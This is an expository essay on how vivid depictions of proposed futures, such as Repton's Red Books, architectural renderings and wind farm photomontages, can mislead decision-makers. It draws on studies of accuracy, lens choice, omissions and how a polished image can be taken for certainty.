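# Why vivid depictions of proposed futures can mislead the people choosing between them

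## What a depiction of the future is asked to do

People who choose between proposed buildings, parks, products or policies can rarely inspect them, because they do not exist yet. They rely instead on depictions, which are pictures, models, mockups, simulations or stories that show the proposed future. Architects make drawings, product designers make prototypes, and planners and forecasters write scenarios, which are narratives of one way the future might unfold. Research on how depictions affect their audience is scattered across landscape planning, psychology, design and forecasting. Much of it is relevant to one practical worry, that a reviewer (anyone who must approve, reject or choose between proposals) may judge the depiction rather than the proposal.

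The English landscape gardener Humphry Repton (1752–1818) presented his proposals to landowners in "Red Books", albums usually bound in red leather and containing a handwritten account of the estate and watercolours with a movable flap. The Garden History Blog's *Repton in a flap! Red Books and theatricality* (2018) explains how he made the watercolours. He first painted the view as it would look after his improvements. He then painted the present state on a separate sheet, cut that sheet just large enough to hide the improvements, and glued it down at one side. The owner saw the estate as it was, then lifted the flap to see the same ground with the changes in place.

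One of Repton's earliest Red Books, for a house called Brandsbury in Middlesex, concerned a fence. According to the Metropolitan Museum of Art's entry on *Sketches and Hints on Landscape Gardening*, lifting the flaps in the printed version removes the fence and opens a view over meadows full of grazing cattle. Repton also argued the case in words and with a cross-section of the hill. The ground at Brandsbury falls away from the house in almost every direction, so a fence across the slope cuts off the distant views, whereas on concave ground the best scenes lie inside the fence. Readers need patience to follow this argument in the diagram, but they can see the open view just by lifting the flaps.

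Repton explained his reason for the device in the preface to his first book, which *The Art of Landscape Gardening* (1907) reprints. A "mere map was insufficient", he wrote, because it could no more convey a landscape than the ground-plan of a house conveys its elevation. Two decades later, in *Fragments on the Theory and Practice of Landscape Gardening* (1816), he added that people who understand a perspective drawing perfectly sometimes have "no idea of a plan, or map". This is still the best argument for depictions. A decision that rests on plans and tables is open only to people who can read them, and many of those who will live with the result cannot. Downes and Lange (2015), in *What you see is not always what you get*, credit Repton as the first practitioner to make before-and-after views systematically. They defend images in public consultation for much the same reason, that images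 convey complex information to a wide variety of viewers. Beresford (2019), in *The Art of Concealment and the Concealment of Art*, argues that the views also gave owners the confidence to make changes that would otherwise have made them nervous, and likens them to a virtual-reality walk-through.

Repton supplied written opinions so that nobody would misunderstand his plans, but then noticed, "with some mortification", that the drawings were the only part of his work that the common observer had time to examine. Sir Walter Scott compared Repton's Red Books to a raree show, a peep-box of moving pictures.

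### Vividness, realism, accuracy and fidelity

When people call an image "lifelike" they may mean any of several things, and the differences matter here.

The usual definition of vividness comes from the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross. They say vivid information attracts and holds attention and excites the imagination to the extent that it is emotionally interesting, concrete and "proximate in a sensory, temporal, or spatial way" (quoted in Blondé and Girandola, 2016, *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness*). A written scenario can therefore be vivid without pictures. Experimenters typically create vividness by replacing a scientific diagram with a photograph, or statistics with a person's story. Across such experiments, Blondé and Girandola found a small-to-medium average effect on attitudes.

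Realism is how closely a depiction resembles a photograph or direct experience, whether or not it is correct. Accuracy is how closely it matches what people later build or what later happens. Product designers use "fidelity" to mean how closely a mockup resembles the finished product in looks and function. A working prototype of a telephone has much higher fidelity than a cardboard model.

A depiction's realism is not a reliable sign of its accuracy. Downes and Lange pass on a warning that current software can produce highly realistic images even from inaccurate data. If a terrain model puts a ridge ten metres too high, for example, the software could show a proposed house hidden behind the ridge, with correct shadows and convincing grass, and the neighbours would discover after construction that they can see all of it. An image can also be accurate without looking realistic. The Macaulay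 Institute's *Visualisation Techniques for Landscape Evaluation*, a review of the technical literature, describes schematic images in which coloured half-acre triangles represent the ground and every tree looks the same. Nobody would mistake such an image for a photograph, but if it is based on a good survey, it can show the ridge at the correct height.

### What a chooser takes from a depiction

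Someone who studies a depiction of a future to make a decision forms judgments about what that future would contain, how likely it is, and how good it would be.

To judge what will be there, viewers must judge form, size, position and material, and even this takes some inference. Repton observed that trees don't help viewers gauge distance, because they come in all sizes, while a horse, sheep or cow varies so little that viewers can work from its apparent size. The cattle in a Repton meadow therefore help viewers judge distances as well as making the scene more charming.

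Likelihood is harder to depict, because an ordinary picture cannot show a probability. Lange (2011), in *99 volumes later*, remarks that three-dimensional visualisations typically do not address uncertainty. Repton's career shows how much uncertainty a picture can leave out. His 1812 design for Sheringham in Norfolk, which he called his favourite work, included a new house and a temple. When the owner, Abbot Upcher, fell ill in 1817, builders had put up only the shell of the house. Upcher died in 1819, the house was not complete until 1839, and the temple was built in 1975, on a slightly different site. Even so, Sheringham is the best surviving example of Repton's work. Daniels and Veale (2014), in *Revealing Repton*, point out that Repton, as a consultant, left execution to owners, stewards and builders, who were free to adapt or ignore his designs. Some owners admired their Red Books so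 much that they kept them as albums of ideal views and never carried out the work. Little more than 40 of his over 400 commissions can be traced on the ground today, but this does not measure how many were completed, because towns have grown over many of the sites and later owners have altered others.

Judging how good a proposed future would be partly means predicting how one would feel in it, which psychologists call affective forecasting. A picture provides only some of the information needed for that prediction. Lange notes that a design may look entirely plausible on paper or on a screen but feel and function quite differently as a real space, and asks what becomes of a beautiful view when there is a highway or a waste dump beside it. Repton wrote in a book of essays that "the happiness of life consists rather in expectation than enjoyment", a view that suited his business, which depended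 on his clients' expectations.

A person can correctly judge from a depiction what a proposed future would look like and still misjudge how likely it is or how much they would enjoy it. For example, a landowner may understand the shape of a new lake from a watercolour but overestimate the chance that anyone will dig it, or the pleasure of living next to it.

Most real decisions also involve comparing options, which may not be depicted equally well. Repton's flap set the present against the proposal, and he painted both while hoping for the commission. Where two proposals compete, one may be shown in attractive watercolours and the other as a plan with a table of costs. A chooser who prefers the first cannot tell how much of that preference comes from the proposal and how much from the depiction. John Claudius Loudon, who later edited Repton's works, saw a better use for the flaps. His editorial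 note, *Criticism of Repton's before and after drawings*, recommends them particularly for ground plans, where they can show different arrangements of one part while the rest of the sheet stays the same.

Modern experimenters rely on the same principle. *A Protocol for Evaluating Contextual Design Principles* (Stamps, 2014) describes a test of whether a tall new house would spoil a street. Participants rated the visual appeal of two images, one of an existing block and one of the same block with a taller house inserted. The existing block scored 5.51 and the altered one 4.94. Because the images differed only in that house, it is the natural explanation for the gap. If one block had been shown in a photograph and the other in a pencil sketch, the difference in medium could also have explained it.

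### Response equivalence

Landscape researchers usually hold that a depiction should achieve response equivalence, which means that people should respond to it as they would to the real thing. Downes and Lange take the idea from the urban designer Donald Appleyard's work of 1977. This standard differs from realism or accuracy because it concerns how viewers respond. Daniel and Meitner (2001), as summarised by Downes and Lange, argued that a visualisation may project a scene accurately and portray its physical conditions correctly, yet still produce perceptions that do not match live experience. Images of wind farms may be an example, since research that Downes and Lange cite indicates that panoramic, wide-angle views can make turbines appear smaller than they are.

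Daniel (1992), as reported by the Macaulay Institute, proposed a form of this standard that researchers can test. Under the proposal, a visualisation is valid to the extent that responses to it correlate with responses to the place itself, and it is detailed enough once more resolution, better colour or animation no longer improves that correlation. The test does not include whether viewers find the image believable. It therefore differs from studies such as *GIS-based visualisation of rural landscapes*, in which survey respondents rated how well images of English countryside communicated its appearance. The ratings gave no evidence of a "sufficient" level of realism below the maximum. They are useful evidence of viewers' opinions of images, but a viewer may think highly of an image that misleads.

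This standard is hard to apply because the real thing does not yet exist when people choose. Researchers therefore test images of places that already exist, or return after construction. Wergles and Muhar (2009), in *The role of computer visualization in the communication of urban design*, compared responses to visualisations of a remodelled square in Vienna with responses on the site, looking at what people noticed, remembered and concluded.

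Overall, pictures have predicted public responses to real places well. Stamps reports data on 967 environments and 6,323 participants, in which responses to static colour images correlated with responses in the field at r = 0.86, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Judgments made in experiments before construction also correlated with judgments of the finished projects at 0.86. The decisions of expert committees, citizen review boards and design regulations correlated with the public's response to finished projects at only 0.09. On these figures, a careful experiment with pictures predicts public taste far better than the procedures that many cities use.

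However, the correlation measures only whether places that score high in pictures also score high in the field, so it does not detect a constant exaggeration. If every rendering scored exactly one point higher than the finished place, the correlation would still be a perfect 1. This exaggeration does not affect a choice between two schemes with equally flattering images, but it matters to someone deciding whether to build at all, as Repton's clients were. These results also come from research studies, and are not evidence that an image commissioned by a developer to win approval is accurate. *Rating reliability and representation validity in scenic landscape assessments* (Palmer and Hoffman, 2001) found that relatively few studies report validity coefficients, and that the reported coefficients give some reason for concern.

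People may also respond to a simulation as they would to the real place in some ways but not in others. *The Use of Virtual Reality to Alter Physical Activity*, a review, describes two studies in which a virtual environment and its real counterpart seemed equally pleasant and relaxing, but people judged other qualities, including spaciousness, differently. In another study, people took more risks when crossing the street in virtual reality than in the real world. People may therefore judge a courtyard's mood fairly well from a simulation but misjudge its size.

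### Shift and error

A shift is any change that a depiction makes in someone's judgment, whether the new judgment is better or worse than the old one. An error is a judgment that some benchmark shows to be wrong. Many studies measure only shifts, and readers easily mistake their results for evidence of error or improvement.

In *City Planning with Augmented Reality* (2020), residents looked through a headset that superimposed benches, lampposts and other street furniture on the site of a park that their city planned to remake. Several had already seen pictures at city meetings and had doubted that they or their neighbours would use the park. Participants told the researchers informally that they had grasped the changes only when they used the headset. A place they knew as unsafe and isolated now felt safe and modern, and made them want to go outside. The headset apparently changed their view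 of the park a great deal, and the researchers infer that such experiences would improve future designs. But virtual lampposts don't light the real park, and the study didn't measure whether the finished park is safe or whether these people walk in it. Without that evidence, we can't tell whether the headset corrected the residents' doubts or misled them.

Three benchmarks can settle such questions. One is the built result, the natural check on judgments of what will be there. Downes and Lange used it when they photographed finished projects from the viewpoints of the original images. A design may change after approval for reasons unrelated to the picture, so they left out projects with major design changes.

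One outcome proves little about a judgment of likelihood. The building of the Sheringham temple in 1975 did not refute anyone who had given it a one-in-ten chance in 1812. The laws of probability offer a test that doesn't depend on the outcome. The probability that two events A and B both happen cannot exceed the probability that A happens: P(A and B) ≤ P(A). So "the house and the temple will both be finished" cannot be more probable than "the house will be finished". A person who ranks the combination higher has committed the conjunction fallacy.

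The benchmark for how good a thing would be is how satisfied people are with it later. Researchers can ask people what they expect to feel, then ask again once they live with the result, to see whether they are disappointed or unexpectedly pleased. This is a weaker test of the choice itself, because people usually live with only one of the options. A landowner who felled an avenue of trees because he liked a watercolour of the proposed view could say whether he liked the real one, but not how he would have felt by then about the trees if he had kept them.

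## How renderings differ from what gets built

Few researchers have compared depictions with the finished site, and designers' records make the comparison difficult. Downes and Lange searched the websites of designers, developers and city councils, but the photographs of finished projects did not match the viewpoints of the earlier images, so they took their own photographs in August 2010.

### Twelve projects in Sheffield and Dublin

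They studied 12 projects, including a suburban park, a street-side play space, a waterside plaza and several university buildings. They analysed 28 images, between one and six for each project, all of which the public had seen. They left out bird's-eye views because nobody can stand at those viewpoints. For each remaining image, they stood as close as they could to its viewpoint, held the camera at a height of about 1.6 metres and photographed the scene at several lens settings. On a computer, they then laid a transparent copy of each photograph over the image to find the closest match, outlined the buildings, trees, lamps and bins in both, and noted the differences.

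Plants varied most, even within a single image. Designers often left out trees and shrubs that already grew on the site, perhaps to open up the view of a new building. Some drew these trees bare, which also opens up the view, while proposed trees usually stood in full leaf. The image of Father Collins Park in Dublin had half-grown trees and climbing plants but only a few scattered reeds, and Downes and Lange found the opposite on the site. The thick reeds softened the hard concrete edge of the promenade, so that part of the park looked better than its image. The image also got the size of the park's wind turbines badly wrong.

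Several images showed less traffic than you would expect on those streets. The image of Chimney Park, a play space in the Dublin Docklands, contains no vehicles, even though the park borders a road. A parent deciding whether a child could play there would want to know about the road.

The items most often missing were railings, traffic lights, signs, litter bins, bollards and security cameras. The image of Jessop West, a building at the University of Sheffield, lacks the tram power lines and the railings along the street. Both were already on the street, so uncertainty about the design can't explain their absence.

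The weather was dry in all 28 images and sunny in most. The season was usually late spring or summer, to judge by the leaves and clothes. In some images, the buildings cast shadows but the people did not.

Many of the viewpoints were above a pedestrian's eye level, which makes objects in the foreground less prominent and can distort the sense of scale. Others were in places where people don't stop to look, such as the middle of a busy road, a tram line or, at Father Collins Park, the water. Perspective was best when the designers had placed a computer model over a photograph of the whole site. In the rendering of Tudor Square in Sheffield, the surrounding buildings were inserted one at a time, at angles that don't match the real ones.

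Many of these differences have innocent causes. Designers usually settle planting details after the images are finished, and clients often cut planting first when money runs short. Neighbouring sites change during construction. Polished granite may gleam in an image, but it would be slippery in the rain, so the builders have to sand it. Even the bins may be missing only because a scene with fewer objects takes less time to make, though Downes and Lange suspect that such a scene also sells better.

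If unfinished decisions were the only cause, however, we would expect errors in both directions, with some images showing too many cars or too much rain. The reeds in Dublin fit that expectation, but leaving out traffic and clutter nearly always makes the scene more attractive. This pattern doesn't prove an intention to deceive, because habit and saving labour could also produce it. Either way, the real road will probably be busier than the one a reviewer sees in the image.

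The sample can't show how common these discrepancies are. Downes and Lange chose two cities they could easily reach and described the discrepancies without counting them. Because they excluded projects with major design changes, they probably understate how far finished places generally differ from early images. They took all their photographs within a week in August, so they could not compare any of the summer scenes with the same place in January. Most importantly, they did not ask anyone whether the discrepancies had affected a judgment, and people may already allow for some of them, such as the absence of Sheffield's rain.

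Groulx (2010), in *Is a Picture Worth a Thousand Words?*, compared people's evaluations of real urban landscapes with their evaluations of two kinds of computer visualization of the same places, one made to be accurate and the other to persuade. To keep the persuasive versions close to professional practice, Groulx first surveyed planning departments and interviewed people who prepare such images. Subtle improvements to the look of the virtual scene raised people's preference for a park and for a street of shops and homes, and considerably affected how safe, well maintained and socially inclusive the places seemed. Because the study also measured responses to the real places, if a persuasive image raises a rating above the real place's rating, the difference is an error.

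### How a correct photograph can misstate size

An image can mislead about size even if its maker leaves nothing out. The best-studied case is the wind farm photomontage, a photograph of the real landscape with the proposed turbines added. How large the turbines look depends on the lens, the size of the print and the viewing distance.

A turbine 150 metres high, seen from 3 kilometres away, spans an angle of arctan(150/3000), or about 2.9 degrees. A lens with a focal length of 50 mm projects it onto the camera's sensor at a height of 50 × 150/3000 = 2.5 mm. If the sensor is 36 mm wide and the print is 360 mm wide, the turbine is enlarged tenfold, to 25 mm. Viewed from 500 mm away, the printed turbine spans arctan(25/500), also about 2.9 degrees, so it looks as large as the real one would from the viewpoint.

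A photographer who changes only the lens gets a different result:

| Focal length | Height of turbine on the print | Angle from 500 mm away | Distance at which the angle is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 mm | 12 mm | about 1.4° | 240 mm |
| 50 mm | 25 mm | about 2.9° | 500 mm |
| 75 mm | 37.5 mm | about 4.3° | 750 mm |

All three photographs are accurate and were taken from the same spot. The turbine appears at the correct angular size when the viewing distance equals the focal length multiplied by the enlargement, so a viewer could see it correctly in the print from the 24 mm lens by holding the page 240 mm from the eyes. Hardly anyone reads a planning document that way, and from a normal distance the turbine in that print looks less than half as tall as it should.

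No lens matches the eye by itself, as the calculation above shows. If an editor shrinks the 50 mm print to half its width to fit a report, the turbine is 12.5 mm high and appears almost as small as it did with the 24 mm lens. Print size therefore matters even when photographers follow the usual advice to use a 50 mm lens. The National Academies' *Environmental Impacts of Wind-Energy Projects* (2007) recommends that lens as the closest match to human vision, and warns that shorter lenses flatten hills and turbines while longer ones exaggerate them.

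Panoramas have the same problem. A photographer makes one by joining several 50 mm frames side by side, so far more of the landscape has to fit across the page. Suppose a panorama covers 90 degrees and is 400 mm wide, with its angles spaced evenly across the sheet. The correct viewing distance is then about 255 mm, and the turbine is less than 13 mm high. Someone who holds the sheet at 500 mm again sees the turbine at about half its proper size.

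In *Hardscrabble Wind Power Project Methods*, Ackerman, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) used Downes and Lange's outlining method to compare simulations of a wind farm in New York State with photographs of the finished turbines. Across seven viewpoints, the simulated height of the turbine shafts was 97.82% accurate on average. This figure somewhat overstates the accuracy, because they measured to the top of each shaft from the bottom edge of the picture. If a turbine 20 mm tall has its top 100 mm above the edge, a 2 mm error counts as 2%, although it is a tenth of the turbine's height. Still, the result is good evidence that competent simulations can put turbines where they will stand.

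### Why the right size may still look too small

People at the site mostly don't pick the 50 mm print as the accurate one, even though it is geometrically correct when viewed from the right distance. *Accuracy of wind farm visualisations* (Takacs and Goulden, 2019), a University of East Anglia study, tested this in North Norfolk, England, where viewers could see two completed wind farms, one with 88 turbines offshore and one with six on land. At three viewpoints, researchers gave 134 passers-by four A3 sheets in random order: the panoramic photomontage from the developer's planning documents, and photographs of the finished wind farm at 50, 75 and 90 mm. The respondents did not know which sheet came from the developer. With the real turbines in front of them, they judged whether those in each image were too small, about right or too large, and ranked the four sheets by accuracy.

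All 134 people judged the turbines in the panorama too small, and 114 said the same of the 50 mm photograph. Half chose "about right" for the 75 mm photograph, while at 90 mm the most common answer was "too large". The 75 mm photograph ranked as the most accurate, with an average rank of 1.61 on a scale where 1 is the most accurate, and the panorama ranked as the least accurate, at 3.76. People concerned about how wind turbines look ranked the same images first and last as people who were not, so the result doesn't seem to come from opponents overstating their case.

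People found the turbines in the panoramas too small even when the researchers made them use the correct viewing distance, so holding the images too far away does not fully explain the problem. None of the respondents had used the recommended distance on their own, although it was on the sheet. Almost all (97%) had not noticed the instruction, and the rest thought it was technical information that did not concern them.

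The comparison was not entirely fair to the panoramas. They were simulations made years earlier, while the other three sheets were photographs of the actual turbines, taken in different light and weather. No panorama of the offshore farm showed the number of turbines eventually built. That mismatch can't be the main reason the panoramas did badly, though, because the panorama of the onshore farm did even worse (3.97) than those of the offshore farm (3.69). A greater weakness is that Takacs and Goulden did not test a 75 mm photomontage, the format they recommend. How well such a simulation worked would depend on its maker's skill as well as on the lens.

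Earlier work in Scotland avoided these problems by leaving out turbines. Peter Hunter and Duncan Livingstone worried that strong opinions about wind farms would bias the answers, so their University of Stirling study, *The Effect of Focal Length on Perception of Scale and Depth* (2012), used ordinary landscapes, such as a mountain across Loch Lomond. At six viewpoints, they asked 346 people which of seven photographs, from 50 to 110 mm, gave the most realistic impression of scale and distance. Of these people, 334 (96.5%) thought the 50 mm photograph made the landmark look too small and too far away. The average choice was 79.3 mm.

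That average calls for some caution because the range ran from 50 to 110 mm, and people who are unsure may choose something near the middle, which is 80 mm. This is less likely to explain the whole result, since the researchers set the range after a pilot survey that also included shorter lenses. Individual choices also varied a good deal. The near-unanimous rejection of the 50 mm photograph is stronger evidence than any exact figure for the ideal lens.

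An image with the correct angles can look too small, perhaps partly because people hold it at arm's length. If someone holds a 360 mm print 600 mm from the eyes, the angles are correct only if the photograph was taken with a 60 mm lens. That is still well short of 75 or 80 mm, so something in perception probably contributes as well. The University of Stirling researchers mention size constancy, the tendency to see a familiar object as the same size however small its image on the retina. If a real view triggers this correction more strongly than a print does, a distant hill would seem larger outdoors than in an accurate print. The researchers also cite an experiment in which perceived distance seemed to depend partly on how much of the picture an object filled. A turbine 25 mm high fills little of a large sheet, while a real landscape has no frame. Takacs and Goulden note that turbines are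 also hard to judge for height because they have no doors or windows to give a sense of scale.

These explanations are tentative. The laboratory experiments that support them mostly used distances of a few hundred metres or less, and the Stirling researchers found little evidence that size constancy applies to wind turbines.

Which image is right therefore depends on the standard. A 75 mm print viewed from 500 mm shows the turbine at one and a half times its true angular height, which an engineer could fairly call an exaggeration. By the standard of response equivalence, the same print may be better, because people who can see the real turbines say that it looks right. But a 75 mm frame takes in only about 27 degrees of the view, against about 40 degrees for a 50 mm frame, so it shows less of the landscape that the turbines would alter. When Takacs and Goulden wrote, official Scottish guidance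 still recommended panoramas.

A photograph with accurate measurements can also hide part of a project because of where it was taken. At one of the Norfolk viewpoints, plants in the foreground hide two of the six turbines. Takacs and Goulden moved about three metres, to the other side of the road, and could see all six.

### What people notice on the site

Even a well-chosen photograph shows the view in only one direction. For *An Exploratory Investigation of the Experience of Visible Wind Turbines*, Palmer, Hoen and Garrity (2026) took seven trained observers to nine viewpoints near wind farms in New York State. The observers rated how prominent each of 35 turbines was and how strongly it seemed to loom over them. They also rated how surrounded they felt by the wind farm as a whole and how much it had changed the scenery.

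They agreed closely about the turbines' prominence and looming, with reliability scores of 0.94 and 0.91, where 1 would mean perfect consistency. The score for feeling surrounded was 0.81. The score was only 0.41 for the change in scenic quality, which is the kind of judgment planners usually want from an image.

People feel more surrounded by turbines when the turbines stand in more directions around them. Palmer and colleagues divided the horizon into eight 45-degree wedges and counted those that contained turbines. The count correlated with the feeling of being surrounded at 0.87, and at 0.92 when they counted only the nearer turbines. A 50 mm photograph covers less than one wedge, so even an accurate one could leave out the turbines behind a resident's house. A panorama covers more of the horizon but makes everything in it smaller. Palmer and colleagues did not show their observers images,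 so they did not measure how much of the experience a picture loses. They also had only seven observers and nine viewpoints, so the correlations could change a good deal in a larger study.

Meade (2018), in *Assessing the use of Photorealistic and Computer Simulated Landscapes*, measured bodily responses to turbines in videos of a real landscape and in a computer simulation. People looked at much the same parts of both, but their skin conductance, a sign of emotional arousal, was quite different. In a further study, people stated similar preferences whether they saw a photomontage or a simulation. A preference survey might therefore miss a difference in how strongly people react. Because the real landscape was shown on video, the experiments don't show how either medium compares with standing beside a turbine.

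Wergles and Muhar studied responses to the remodelling of a square in Vienna. Half of the 76 participants visited the finished square, and the other half looked at a series of visualizations of the proposal. The researchers then analysed the content of their answers to open questions. The two groups differed on texture, movement, interaction and the sensory qualities of the design, which the visualizations conveyed poorly. But the visualizations conveyed some aspects of the design better than the square did, because they drew attention to whatever was in the centre or the foreground.

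This advantage is also a reason for caution. Because nothing in the image competes with the new paving, it may be a better guide to the designer's idea, but it doesn't show whether people crossing the square on a weekday morning would notice the paving at all. Whether the idea or the experience matters more depends on the decision, and one city square isn't enough evidence to establish how large the difference usually is.

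### The Marble Arch Mound

In July 2021 Westminster City Council opened a temporary artificial hill beside Marble Arch in London to bring visitors back to the West End. Images by its architects, MVRDV, showed the hill thickly covered with grass, bushes and trees of several species, according to the architecture website Architizer. Visitors, some of whom had paid to enter, found a thin, brownish layer of sedum, a low succulent plant, that barely hid the structure underneath. One person in a video accompanying the BBC's *Marble Arch Mound* said, "I wouldn't pay £4 to walk up a hill." The council stopped taking bookings before the end of the month and later dropped the entrance fee.

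MVRDV answered that the plants needed more time and that the weather had been unexpectedly dry. Both may be true, but the hill was due to close in January 2022, so an image of well-grown plants may have depicted a date after the demolition. Architizer suggests that the temporary design made the problem worse, because it probably led the architects to build on scaffolding, which could hold only a little soil. Before planting began, a reviewer could have asked how deep the soil would be and what date the picture showed.

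Lush renderings do sometimes come true. Architizer gives the example of Bosco Verticale in Milan, a pair of residential towers with trees and shrubs on the balconies, where the plants were still flourishing seven years after completion. Its designers chose species that suited the climate and provided deep planters, a central water supply and regular maintenance. None of these is easy to notice in a rendering, and a picture of the London hill could look just as green without them.

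The project also cost £6 million, up from a forecast of £3.3 million, according to Dezeen's *Council deputy leader resigns due to "unacceptable" rise in Marble Arch Mound*. The deputy leader, Melvyn Caplan, who had led the project, resigned, and the council began an internal review. Estates Gazette's *Scathing Marble Arch Mound report finds ‘unacceptable’ failings* reports that the review concluded managers had deliberately hidden the rising costs from council members and bypassed the normal checks to finish on time. The BBC adds that senior officers had lied about how much money the hill would make, and that the council's leaders had received "overly optimistic financial updates".

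These findings about the Mound concern management and money, and they suggest that figures misled the council's leaders at least as much as images did. The brown sedum is clear evidence that the rendering was inaccurate and disappointed visitors, but it doesn't establish that a duller rendering would have led the council to refuse the project. The case is also famous because it failed, so it is no guide to how often renderings of greenery turn out this badly.

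### How proposers choose what to show

The people who make renderings are fairly open about the choices involved. In *Rendering Affective Atmospheres*, Mélix and Christmann (2022) collected 687 renderings of two very large developments, Hudson Yards in New York and Eko Atlantic in Lagos. They sorted the images by type, traced when each appeared, and interviewed four professional visual artists, two of whom had worked on Hudson Yards.

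Rendering artists rely heavily on light to make buildings look appealing. In one view of Hudson Yards, the new glass towers reflect the sky and the buildings around them, and older brick buildings fill the foreground, which makes the towers seem already part of the city. One artist described trying to make reflections very realistic and then pushing them "to the best-case scenario". Many renderings likewise show a building as it could look, but only in unusually good conditions. The towers may look that way for twenty minutes on a clear evening, so a reviewer who takes the image for an average day will be wrong about how they look for most of the year.

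Artists also choose the people and objects in a rendering and place them one by one. A rendering of a promenade at Eko Atlantic shows young shoppers, trees, clean paving and pleasure boats, but no cars. "Usually the influence comes in what's not shown", one artist explained in an interview, because the clients don't want people talking about certain things. Another said that the aim was to "limit the imagination as much as possible". Downes and Lange could only infer motives from missing railings and traffic, but these interviews confirm that at least some omissions are deliberate. Only four artists were interviewed, so we can't tell how many.

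One artist said, however, that over the previous five to ten years clients had come to want images closer to reality, so that buyers would not be disappointed when they arrived. This gives developers a reason to be accurate about things a buyer will inspect, such as the view from an apartment, but less reason to be accurate about how a tower will affect a street three blocks away, whose residents are not customers.

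Renderings change as the project does. Architects, developers and others ask for revisions, and Mélix and Christmann regard each published rendering as a compromise between these parties at the time. A rendering can also mislead without anyone intending it, because it can remain in circulation after that compromise no longer holds, and viewers may not know which version they are looking at.

The renderings of Hudson Yards and Eko Atlantic resemble one another, although the two cities are very different. Mélix and Christmann found only 19 types of image for Hudson Yards and 18 for Eko Atlantic, with much the same angles and framing. They argue that the number of images gives viewers the impression of having seen the whole place from every side. One artist similarly said that a shopping mall had appeared in so many pictures that people would find it familiar. The researchers studied the images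 and their makers but not their audience, so the effect on viewers is a plausible guess. Construction at Eko Atlantic appeared to be on hold when they wrote, and most of the project's 318 renderings could not be checked against a finished place.

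## When a finished look is taken for certainty

Published renderings rarely come with a list of the decisions behind them, so reviewers usually have to guess how settled a design is. The finish of the image is an obvious clue. A loose pencil sketch looks like a first idea, while a glossy image with reflections in the windows looks ready to build.

### Why finish can be a useful clue

A polished image normally takes more work than a rough one, and designers don't like to waste work, so they normally make the main decisions before they polish anything. Someone who sees a polished image can therefore infer that the designers have probably made those decisions. A more optimistic viewer might also infer that they have checked the details.

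In *The Role of Sketch Finish and Style in User Responses*, Macomber and Yang (2011) timed an engineering student drawing a cube, a chair and a mobile phone in several styles. A rough shaded sketch of the phone took one minute, a clean one took seven, and a computer-aided design (CAD) model took two hours. People who later ranked the drawings online often called the rough line drawings "rushed". Those who disliked the half-finished shaded drawings, which still had construction lines, often called them "incomplete" or "unsure", although "unsure" may have described the viewer rather than the drawing.

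Architects also say they save exact images for later stages. In *Assessing the Effect of Non-Photorealistic Rendered Images in CAD*, Schumann, Strothotte and colleagues (1996) gave a questionnaire to about 150 architects and architecture students in Germany, and 54 returned it. They all saw the same student design as an exact line plot, a shaded image and a computer drawing that looked like a pencil sketch. Of those who regularly used CAD, 53% would show a client the sketch as a first draft, but only 8% would use it for the final presentation. People who preferred the sketch for a first draft generally explained that it showed that the design was preliminary and did not draw attention to undecided details.

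We can use these answers to estimate roughly how much a client could learn from the style of an image. If there were 100 first drafts and 100 final presentations, the architects' figures imply that sketches would accompany 53 of the drafts and 8 of the final presentations. A client who saw a sketch could therefore be 53/(53 + 8), or about 87%, sure that it was a first draft. Shaded images would accompany 22 of the drafts and 42 of the final presentations, so a client who saw one could be only 42/(42 + 22), or about 66%, sure that the design was final.

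The estimate is crude, because only about 36 respondents used CAD regularly, some chose more than one image for the draft, and all of them described what they would do rather than what they had done. Still, it suggests that even in 1996 a sketch was a much more reliable sign of an unsettled design than a shaded image was of a settled one.

### How the clue fails

The client in this example learns something from a shaded image only because architects use such images more often for final presentations than for drafts. If software makes them nearly free, architects have little reason to save them for final presentations. Once every draft and final presentation comes with a shaded image, the probability that the client is looking at a final presentation falls from 66% to 50%, where it stood before the client saw the image. Image generators can now produce a finished-looking view from a sentence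 or two, before anyone has designed anything.

A polished image can also hide indecision. An architect who hasn't chosen between brick and timber can leave a wall blank in a sketch, but a photorealistic image has to show some surface there. The architect may pick brick for the time being, and the client can't tell from the image that the choice isn't final.

Software has made a rough look just as easy to produce as a finished one. Schumann and colleagues used their own program to make the pencil sketch from the same geometric model as the other two images, so the design was equally settled in all three. A developer who wanted to seem open to suggestions could present a finished scheme as a pencil sketch.

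Sometimes a polished image does show a settled design, but only because the designers settled it while polishing the image. Macomber and Yang point out that a more finished drawing requires more choices, and that designers may become attached to those choices and stop exploring too early. A viewer would then be right that the design is settled, but wrong to assume that anyone had compared it with the alternatives.

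Polishing an image doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. Two hours spent rendering reflections will not correct a wrong measurement of the site. Macomber and Yang cite research in which the realism of engineers' sketches was unrelated to the quality of the eventual design, while early use of dimensioned drawings did correlate with the outcome. This makes sense, because someone else can check a dimension. However, they also cite a study that found a relationship between the outcome and shaded or three-dimensional sketching.

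### Do people trust realistic images more?

An experiment with thirty novice users tested whether people assume that more realistic displays are based on better data. The users looked at large stereoscopic views of natural and built features in a photorealistic style, a CAD style and a sketch style, and rated how confident they were that each type of view was a credible representation of the real place. Confidence was highest for the photorealistic views, lower for the CAD views and lowest for the sketches.

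This shift in trust would be an error only if the photorealistic views were no more accurate than the others. The ratings also don't measure how people would act on their confidence. Someone may rate a sketch low for credibility and still use it sensibly to find a building.

Research in product design has tested more directly whether people take a finished look for certainty. Ozcelik Buskermolen, Terken and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of Visual Quality and Animation of Concept Representations on Users’ Responses*, showed 48 people a concept for a hospital room whose light and sound change gradually. Some saw sketchy pictures and others saw refined ones, either as a series of stills or as a simple animation. People who saw the refined pictures were more convinced that the real room would behave as shown, but they did not understand the concept any better or find it more appealing.

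The greater confidence had no basis in the project, because both groups were judging the same early concept. If anything, the group that saw the refined picture should have been less confident, because a refined picture specifies more details than a sketch, and the real room could differ from it in more ways. The experiment can't show which group's confidence was more accurate, since there was no finished room to compare with the pictures.

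An earlier experiment did not find this effect. Ozcelik Buskermolen and colleagues report that van den Hende and colleagues presented product stories with drawings, photorealistic images or animation, and the format made no significant difference to people's belief that the product would behave as described. Photorealism may therefore raise confidence only in some conditions, such as when the alternative is very sketchy. There are too few studies to assume that every polished image makes people overconfident.

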